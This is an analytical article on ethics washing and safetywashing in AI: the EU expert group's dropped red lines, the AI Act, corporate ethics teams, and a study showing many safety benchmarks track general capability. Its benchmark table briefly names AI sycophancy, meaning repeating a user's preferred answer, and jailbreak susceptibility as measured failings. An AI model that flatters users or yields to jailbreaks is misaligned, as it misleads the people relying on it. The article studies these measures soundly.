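# Ethics Washing and Safetywashing in AI, 2018–2026

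## Voluntary ethics in place of law, 2018–2019, and the EU law that followed

Ethics washing means using ethical talk, boards or guidelines to appear responsible and to delay or avoid binding rules. The term is modelled on the older word "greenwashing", which describes companies advertising a concern for the environment that their business does not show. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies apply it mostly to self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes, applies and can change its own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Safetywashing, a later and related charge, means that companies or researchers present work as progress in AI safety when it improves safety no more than general progress in AI would.

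The term "ethics washing" predates 2019, when the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger is often said to have coined it. It appears in the full title of Wagner's (2018) book chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, where a footnote credits the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. The companion term, "ethics shopping", comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission and feared that a patchwork of rules would send AI work to regions with lower standards. Wagner uses the term more broadly, to mean choosing the least demanding of many ethical frameworks.

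### Wagner's argument

Wagner describes policy makers who agree that something must be done about technology but cannot say what. They turn to ethics because it looks like a policy and is easier to agree on than a law. In this setting, he writes, ethics has become the new industry self-regulation.

Wagner's company example is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. A hospital trust had shared the health data of 1.6 million people with DeepMind without a legal basis. Wagner recalls a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted, and blamed the British government for the data scandal. This is a single remark, paraphrased by Wagner, so it illustrates but does not establish his claim that a framework meant to go beyond the law can also give a company an opportunity to ignore the law.

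Wagner's main case, however, is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes its laws. In 2018 the Commission announced ethics guidelines for AI that would rest on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and build on a statement by the EGE. The Charter is already law, and Wagner asks why the Commission, if it wanted those rights respected, did not simply call for their implementation in digital technology. The EGE's principles only partly match the Charter. They cover human dignity, but they add sustainability and leave out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

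Wagner's central claim is therefore that people can go to court over a legal right, but have no recourse under guidelines that restate the same right as an ethical imperative, which a company may choose whether to respect. The Commission did threaten stricter regulation, but it didn't specify what would trigger it or what it would contain. Wagner infers that violations would have to be frequent and widely known before the Commission acted, and he calls the resulting rights "potential fundamental rights". He points out that anyone who wants such rights to become binding has a reason to violate them often, since only violations would lead to a law.

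This argument has a gap. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it applies to private companies mainly through legislation such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Restating it in guidelines therefore did not take away any legal claim people already had against an AI company. The guidelines could, however, take the place of legislation that would have created new claims, and later events can test that prediction.

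Wagner does not dismiss ethics as such. He concedes that his picture is unfair to many proponents, who think long and hard about ethical frameworks, and he holds that law and ethics can both improve conduct, especially when engineers are designing a system. What he wants is a minimum standard to separate "thick" approaches from "thin" ones, whether their language is that of ethics or of human rights. A thick approach has to:

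1. bring in all relevant stakeholders from outside, early and regularly;
2. provide a mechanism for independent external oversight, which need not be public;
3. make decisions by a transparent procedure that shows why it reached them;
4. develop a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for selecting some values, ethics and rights over others;
5. ensure that ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights;
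6. state clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner found that both DeepMind and the Commission fell short on many of these points. He was judging the Commission on a plan, since no draft of the guidelines existed yet.

### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission gave the job to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which it set up in June 2018 with 52 members. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, draws on interviews with members. They counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including the lobby associations. Ten organisations in the group worked on consumer protection and civil rights, and four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member, thought industry dominated the group. It had no academic expert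 on data protection. The software company SAP had in effect three representatives: an employee, its lobby association, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI to rule out whatever their benefits. They held several workshops, and their proposals included ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure of this. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.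 Nobody disputes that the words were removed, but the accounts of who removed them come from Metzinger and Pachl, both disappointed members, and Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, worked for a company himself.

The softening was well under way by 18 December 2018, when the group published a draft for consultation. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed the four topics as "critical concerns", under a notice that the members had not agreed on the extent to which the topics were concerns. The group asked for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out when citizens were scored in a limited field. It granted that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage, but backed a European Parliament resolution that called for a common, legally binding position on them.

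Academics as well as industry pressed for deletions. The draft also contained a passage on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. The drafters argued that the harm could be very high, even if the probability might be very low. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Google had just picked for its short-lived ethics council, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. Only a footnote recording the disagreement remained.

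The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. They set out four principles, seven requirements (including human oversight, data governance and transparency) and a list of questions for developers. That month Metzinger told a meeting of European university leaders that ethics washing had become an industry. He defined it, in remarks quoted by Times Higher Education, as a practice in which people "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or prevent new policy and regulation. He accused governments of ethics washing too.

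Metzinger judged the guidelines more generously than that definition suggests. In a newspaper essay excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them lukewarm, deliberately vague and a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes a further passage in which Metzinger praises their legal anchoring in European values as excellent. He thought the guidelines had been damaged by the loss of material on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

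### The coordinator's defence

Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who had coordinated the group, answered both Wagner and the wider charge of ethics washing. She was defending her own work, but she also had inside knowledge of it. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) argues first that the criticism was misdirected, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and its expert groups have no power to make law. She also describes how the group responded when commenters on the draft raised the suspicion of ethics washing. A small legal task force reviewed the text and made "lawful" and "ethical" separate conditions of trustworthy AI, alongside "robust". The group also repeated that its guidelines were no substitute for regulation.

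On the missing red lines, Smuha points to a passage about trade-offs. The group wrote that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". This is a real limit that critics tend to overlook, but it leaves developers to decide which systems it covers, whereas the red lines would have listed them.

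Smuha's argument from procedure is weaker. She argues that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views, and that every member had the right to publish a dissent but none did. But consensus also allowed any bloc to keep a red line out. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held 26 of the 52 seats and, if united, could not have lost by simple majority. A signature does not prove agreement either, since Metzinger signed. Smuha adds that opinion on the most controversial points, such as artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can) and the principle of beneficence, often did not divide by stakeholder group. She does not mention the red lines, so her account and Pachl's can both be true.

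The finished guidelines meet Wagner's six criteria better than the plan he had judged. The group received more than 500 outside comments, tied its principles to the Charter and denied that ethics could replace law. It published a summary of how it had handled the comments, but the public learned what had happened to the red lines from interviews. For conflicts between law and ethics, the group offered only the hope that society would try to align the two. The guidelines provide no independent oversight. The group completed its assessment list in July 2020, after a pilot phase with companies and other organisations, and the European Commission describes the list as a self-assessment checklist.

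### From guidelines to legislation

Smuha's best evidence against Wagner's prediction is the policy recommendations that the same 52 people wrote at the Commission's request. They published these on 26 June 2019, within three months of finishing their ethics guidelines. In them, the allegedly captured group called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns. For systems with a significant impact on human lives, it wanted the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before use.

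Klöver and Fanta report one concrete delay, in November 2018, when the group stopped discussing laws for fear of finishing the guidelines late. The two journalists thought this benefited Digitaleurope's member companies. The December draft promised the recommendations for May 2019, and they came less than two months late.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a White Paper, a discussion document, on 19 February 2020. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had written the paper without the group's direct input and had ignored autonomous weapons. They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Yet the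 White Paper proposal they liked best, a check on AI products before sale, closely resembles the prior oversight the group had recommended. They complained that it covered only sectors classed as high-risk.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Metzinger remained critical in a July interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), saying that large companies wanted only voluntary commitments and staged pseudo-debates to buy time. He thought industry had one good argument, that high standards could push research into countries with low ones. The EGE had called such relocation ethics shopping.

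### The four red lines in the AI Act

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI by risk and bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires certain others to disclose that they are AI. The four proposals of 2018 had very different outcomes.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Out of scope, if the system serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | No date |
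| Citizen scoring | Ban, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context | February 2025 |
| Facial identification | Ban on real-time police use in public spaces, with exceptions; high-risk duties for most other remote identification | February 2025 for the ban; December 2027 for the duties |
| AI that hides what it is | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |

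The ban on citizen scoring comes closest to a red line in the original sense. The concern in the December 2018 draft was scoring by public authorities, but the ban also covers private companies.

The EU's limits on facial identification are much weaker than Metzinger and Bergmann wanted. Police may still use real-time recognition in public to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. The Act treats identification from recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban it.

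The disclosure duty is arguably closer to the proposal than the partial ban on facial recognition, even though it looks like the mildest outcome. A chatbot that must identify itself as AI cannot lawfully pass as human. The duty has exceptions, for instance where the use of AI is obvious or where the law authorises a system for detecting crime.

The proposal failed completely on weapons. In the interview, Metzinger gave his opinion that this was a success of the arms lobby, but he offered no evidence. He also recalled that some members of the group had preferred to leave the matter to national governments. That preference fits the EU treaties, which reserve national security to the member states.

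### The timetable as of December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the eight original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. The disclosure rules took effect the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They require chatbots to tell users that they are AI and deepfakes to carry a label.

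A ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A grace period for older generative systems ended the same day, and their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fines as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaching the ban, and 15 million euros or 3% for failing to mark output, whichever is higher in each case.

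The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They cover systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for sensitive fields from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). It also postponed the duties for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus softened a duty already in force as well, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

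The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the amended timetable to delays in technical standards and national authorities, neither of which is related to ethics guidelines. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission argued that without standards, companies would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check.

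### Did the guidelines delay the law or prepare it?

If the prediction was that ethics would replace law, it failed. The EU has a binding act with large fines, and the act deals with three of the four proposed red lines. Wagner's mechanism, in which rights become binding only after enough violations, fits the ninth ban well but not the ban on citizen scoring. Legislators justified the ninth ban by writing that the proliferation of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition. The EU banned citizen scoring with China as the warning example, without waiting for a comparable scheme at home.

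Metzinger's charge of delay is harder to test. The first bans applied a little over six years after the draft guidelines, but less than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application, from January 2012 to May 2018. Any delay that the guidelines caused therefore most likely falls between the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 and its draft law of April 2021. The only recorded interruption in those three years is the pause of November 2018. Neither the record nor this one comparison with the GDPR shows whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner if it had never asked for guidelines.

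The argument that the voluntary guidelines prepared the way for the law rests on their shared content. The Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles, and its high-risk requirements cover much of the same ground, including human oversight, data governance, robustness and transparency. This overlap makes the guidelines a plausible source for what the law contains, but it does not show that they led the EU to legislate, which von der Leyen had promised to do for her own political reasons. Most of the requirements that overlap with the guidelines will now not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, while citizen scoring, which the expert group would not name as a red line, has been illegal in the EU since February 2025.

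## What company ethics teams stopped, and how they fared, 2018–2023

By the end of 2019, "ethics" had become a suspect word in technology policy. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that the suspicion had gone too far. "Ethics bashing" is her term for dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word.

Bietti traces ethics bashing to three mistakes. People who bash ethics mistake moral philosophy for a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour, treat it as an alternative to political representation and organising, or dismiss it as academic talk about problems that need practical answers. In each case they confuse ethics with something a company can set up and own, such as a board or a checklist. Bietti sees ethics as a mode of inquiry that can be used to question any practice and compare policies. Ethics in this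 sense does not favour self-regulation. Wagner's case for enforceable rights over guidelines is itself partly a moral argument.

Bietti concedes much to Wagner's side. She accepts that ethics washing is on the rise and says the word "ethics" has been "weaponized" in support of deregulation and self-regulation. Wagner had also proposed criteria for good ethics, so their positions are closer than they may appear.

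But her defence of moral philosophy does not vindicate what companies do under its name. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, drew on interviews and fieldwork from 2014 to 2019 and found that ethicists relatively rarely do this work in firms. They also describe a dilemma in which employees told to "be fair" will each apply a different idea of fairness, but employees given a precise list of harms may feel free to do anything not on it. The bigger firms regarded ethics as a kind of insurance against public alarm, though practice varied considerably. Distinguishing ethical inquiry from this kind of insurance requires looking at what the programmes stopped.

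### Projects refused, restricted or withdrawn

Defenders of company ethics point to cases in which a company's own ethics or safety staff or rules stopped, changed or delayed something it would otherwise have done. Reuters collected several in interviews with the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM for a report that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021).

The most convincing example is a lending project that Google turned down. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud unit to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it early. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other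 marginalised groups. The committee also ruled out all other deals on creditworthiness until research on bias had advanced enough. Google therefore gave up its early entry, although it told its sales team that it aimed to build such products someday.

Euronews also describes other, less clear-cut cases. Google's company-wide review council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotions, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. IBM's AI board declined to customise face recognition for a client who wanted to spot fevers and face coverings early in the pandemic, because it decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy. Euronews gives no figure for what either decision cost.

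Microsoft compromised on software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software might help people with impaired speech, but it might also be used to make political deepfakes. A panel debated it for more than two years and then approved a full release in February 2021, on condition that Microsoft verify the speaker's consent and that staff trained in company policy approve each purchase.

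Two years earlier, in April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford University that the company had refused outright to sell face recognition to a California law enforcement agency. The agency wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras to scan everyone they pulled over. Microsoft concluded that the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would misidentify women and minorities more often and lead police to hold innocent people for questioning. Smith also said that Microsoft had agreed to supply the technology to a prison, where it expected a narrower use. He did not name the agency or the people inside Microsoft who had objected, or say how much the lost sale was worth, so outsiders cannot judge how close it came to going through.

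Twitter's withdrawal of its automatic image cropping is much better documented. From 2018 an algorithm chose which part of a photo to show in a preview by predicting where people would look first. In September 2020 users posted examples in which it kept a white face and cut out a Black one. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team then paired photos of people from different groups and recorded which person the algorithm picked. Without bias, each group would win half the time. In the results that Twitter published in May 2021, the departures from that even split were:

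| Comparison | Group favoured | Difference from parity |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

The team did not confirm another suspicion, that the algorithm tended to crop to women's bodies. Only about 3% of images, for men and women alike, were centred on something other than the head. Twitter still began to show standard photos in full on its mobile apps, and concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture. This was an internal win, but users had spotted the problem, and the change cost Twitter little because the feature earned little by itself.

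Microsoft reviews uses of AI that it considers "sensitive", meaning they could have significant effects on people or society, for instance on life opportunities, physical safety or human rights (Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). It carried out more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, along with nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features (Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026)). Nearly 30% of the sensitive cases were systems built for particular customers. A review can end in approval, so these figures don't show how many uses Microsoft stopped. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy specific applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

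### The council, the dismissals and the cuts

Google announced an outside ethics council of eight members on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google's own staff, acting on ethical grounds, were largely responsible for bringing down the council, though critics often cite it as failed ethics washing. The council was to meet only four times that year and could not have vetoed a product. Still, its end left Google's reviews to the company's own managers and engineers, without the independent external oversight Wagner had asked for.

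The best-known conflict was also at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI research team. In November 2020 an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Gebru set conditions for staying. Google rejected them and told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

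Neither side disputes that managers tried to keep Google's name off a critique of a technology central to the company's business, but Google and the two researchers disagree about motives and about who broke which rule. The credit committee had formal authority over a deal in a market that Google had not yet entered, whereas Gebru and Mitchell had expertise and a public reputation but no power over the products they wrote about.

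An ethics team's formal authority can also disappear. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days laid off about half its staff, including most of the team that had tested the cropping algorithm. The layoffs were too broad to be good evidence of hostility to ethics in particular, but they left Twitter without most of the people who might have found further faults.

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles, had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Platformer, the newsletter that broke the story, obtained a recording in which an executive attributed the reorganisation to pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers very fast. Former members also said that Microsoft had tested an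 image generator without the protections they had proposed for artists. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool in response to their concerns. The layoffs ended only part of Microsoft's programme, because it kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which runs the sensitive-use reviews.

Google's weapons pledge is mixed evidence that ethics commitments restrained companies. In 2018 about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew it and in June published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not have been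 the deciding reason. The principles never barred other military work, and in 2022 Google won a share of the successor contract.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. The earlier pledge had set a real limit for more than six years, but Google could delete it without asking anyone, which critics see as the weakness of self-regulation.

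### What gave ethics staff influence

Interviews with staff show everyday work that seldom makes the news. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

Most interviewees found product teams friendly, but trouble started when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Managers rewarded progress on revenue or user numbers, while the benefit of avoiding harm was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

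Staff had little formal power and got results through persuasion. They looked for allies in middle management and found out whose opinion counted on a team. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Teams were most likely to take advice while a product was still an idea. A few interviewees worked at companies with mandatory impact assessments, where a committee had to approve sensitive projects, and they usually thought well of the assessments. Elsewhere, individuals bore the risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection.

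Ali and colleagues therefore reject the simple charge that company ethics work is only for show. The staff they met were trying to change products and sometimes did, but whether a problem got fixed depended too much on who raised it and who heard it.

A second study shows the limits of formal procedures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring didn't disrupt anyone's schedule. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

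In these interviews, two arguments persuaded product teams: that a regulator might object, and that the product would work better. Teams rarely prioritized concerns that fitted neither argument. This complicates the idea that company ethics takes the place of law. Companies can use ethics work to stave off regulation, as Metzinger charged, but the employees who do this work have more influence when regulation exists or seems likely.

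Conditions have since improved, but unevenly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. Before 2023, responsible AI work often depended on individual advocates who improvised; later studies more often describe dedicated roles, routine fairness tests and required documentation. Yet more than 120 of the papers, from both periods, report that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which might incline them to favor industry, so their finding on priorities carries some weight.

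### Which decisions become public

Nobody has a representative sample of these decisions, because companies choose which refusals to announce. Google described its credit decision to Reuters nine months after Gebru's departure, when it had good reason to show that its reviews worked. The account may be accurate, but the same ethics chiefs had less reason to volunteer cases in which executives overruled them.

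Counting headlines would exaggerate conflict, because a dismissed researcher has a story and often a motive to tell it, while a product team that quietly drops a bad idea after a meeting gives reporters nothing to write about. Counting company announcements would have the opposite bias and exaggerate restraint.

Interview studies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those agreements can cover successes as well as failures, so it is unclear which way the missing interviews bias the results. Ahlawat and colleagues left out legal and policy teams, who may see more of the refusals made on compliance grounds. Interviewing also has limits as a method, yet 106 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used interviews, and only three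 observed people in their working context.

Some failures leave no record of an ethics reviewer being overruled, because no one asked for a review. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Better statistics would settle part of the dispute. These would include the number of reviews, how many ended in refusal or new conditions, and how often executives overruled the reviewers. A low refusal rate alone would be ambiguous, since it could mean that reviewers approve almost everything or that product teams have learned not to propose the worst ideas. A record of overruled advice would be harder to explain away, but companies have the least reason to publish it.

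## Safety benchmarks that rise with general ability, 2022–2026

AI companies publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models on qualities such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. If a benchmark's scores rise whenever models become more capable in general, a company can present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work.

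### A word from the forums

Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term "safetywashing" on 1 July 2022 in a short post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. The field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was attracting more money and attention, and Scholl expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects helped alignment. Scholl gave the example of a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl knew of the plan only from the company's website.

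Dan Hendrycks, who later had the idea for the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, replied as "Dan H" that his group had introduced "X-Risk Sheets" for this problem. These are questionnaires for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk from AI. But they depend on the researchers' own account of how their work helps, and researchers can write such an account for almost any paper.

*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defined safetywashing more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. A company might pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient, as in ethics shopping. It might say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as unbiased answers. It might also publicise a safety team that has little power, or spread the idea that worries about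 AI safety are crazy.

A commenter on that post raised a lasting objection. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to show objectively that a company's approach is wrong. The commenter feared that people would use the term as a "bludgeon" against anyone who preferred a different approach. For example, a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy might work on near-term harms instead and make AI safer, but others could still accuse that researcher of safetywashing. Vaintrob did not want the term used that way either, but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to farm animals was as clear as the comparison implied.

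### How to measure it

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) defined the charge so that people can test it without first agreeing on the right approach to safety. The 12 researchers, nine of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked whether models' scores on common safety benchmarks simply follow their general ability. Where they do, a developer can raise the score by training a larger model, without any differential safety progress (an improvement in safety properties larger than the accompanying improvement in general ability).

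Their method has four steps:

1. Put the results of *m* models on *b* ordinary benchmarks into a matrix *B*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They used 12 benchmarks, covering such things as mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense.
2. Standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because of its scale.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the columns that spreads the models out the most. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its standardised results, or (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ for model *i*.
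4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, arrange the scores so that higher means safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation with the capabilities scores. The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance across 26 chat models and 78.3% across 27 base models, which have not been trained as assistants. One number per model therefore summarises most of the differences between models on these tests.

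Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the models. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ability and safety ranks. If five made-up models have ability ranks 1 to 5 and safety ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is then 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%, and the safety ranking is almost the same as the ability ranking. If the safety ranks are instead 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26. The correlation is then 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, which means the more able models tend to do slightly worse on safety.

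For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The ordinary AI benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called correlations below 40% low, but that threshold is a convention, and their sample was too small to apply it precisely. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is consistent with a true value from about 0 to 70%. Even this range assumes that the models are unrelated, but eight of them were different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5.

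### What the benchmarks tracked

The table gives some of the results for chat models. The last column shows the correlation with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) for models where an estimate was possible.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
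| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions in multiple-choice questions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstands prompts meant to get around its refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
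| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity (part of WMDP) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

GPQA is on the list because its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate with general ability. They did not choose the benchmarks at random, so the proportion depends on their selection. They saw a possible pattern in the ethics results. ETHICS tests moral knowledge, which more capable models have more of, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behaviour. They warned against relying on that distinction without measurements.

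Small changes to a test can also move it across the 40% line. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA and another model graded them for truth alone, the correlation with general ability was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A weak model can stay truthful by declining to comment, but it needs more ability to give answers that are also informative.

The study's clearest example from a company concerns BBQ, a test for social bias. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others supply the missing facts and mostly test reading comprehension. Scores on the second kind had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's creators had included those questions only for contrast, but Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues called this a mistake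 but did not show that Google meant to mislead anyone.

Some of the researchers had a stake in the results because they had helped create ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and HarmBench, which supplied the harmful requests for the jailbreak tests. ETHICS had one of the highest correlations with general ability in the study, but the other three were found to be less open to safetywashing.

### When accuracy passes for calibration

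A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, a sound metric that can become misleading. In its simplest form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

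Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are:

- 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The first model is only more accurate, though its Brier score makes it look much better calibrated. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term. The calibration error is zero for both models, so the whole score comes from refinement, which for a model with one fixed confidence level is its accuracy times its error rate.

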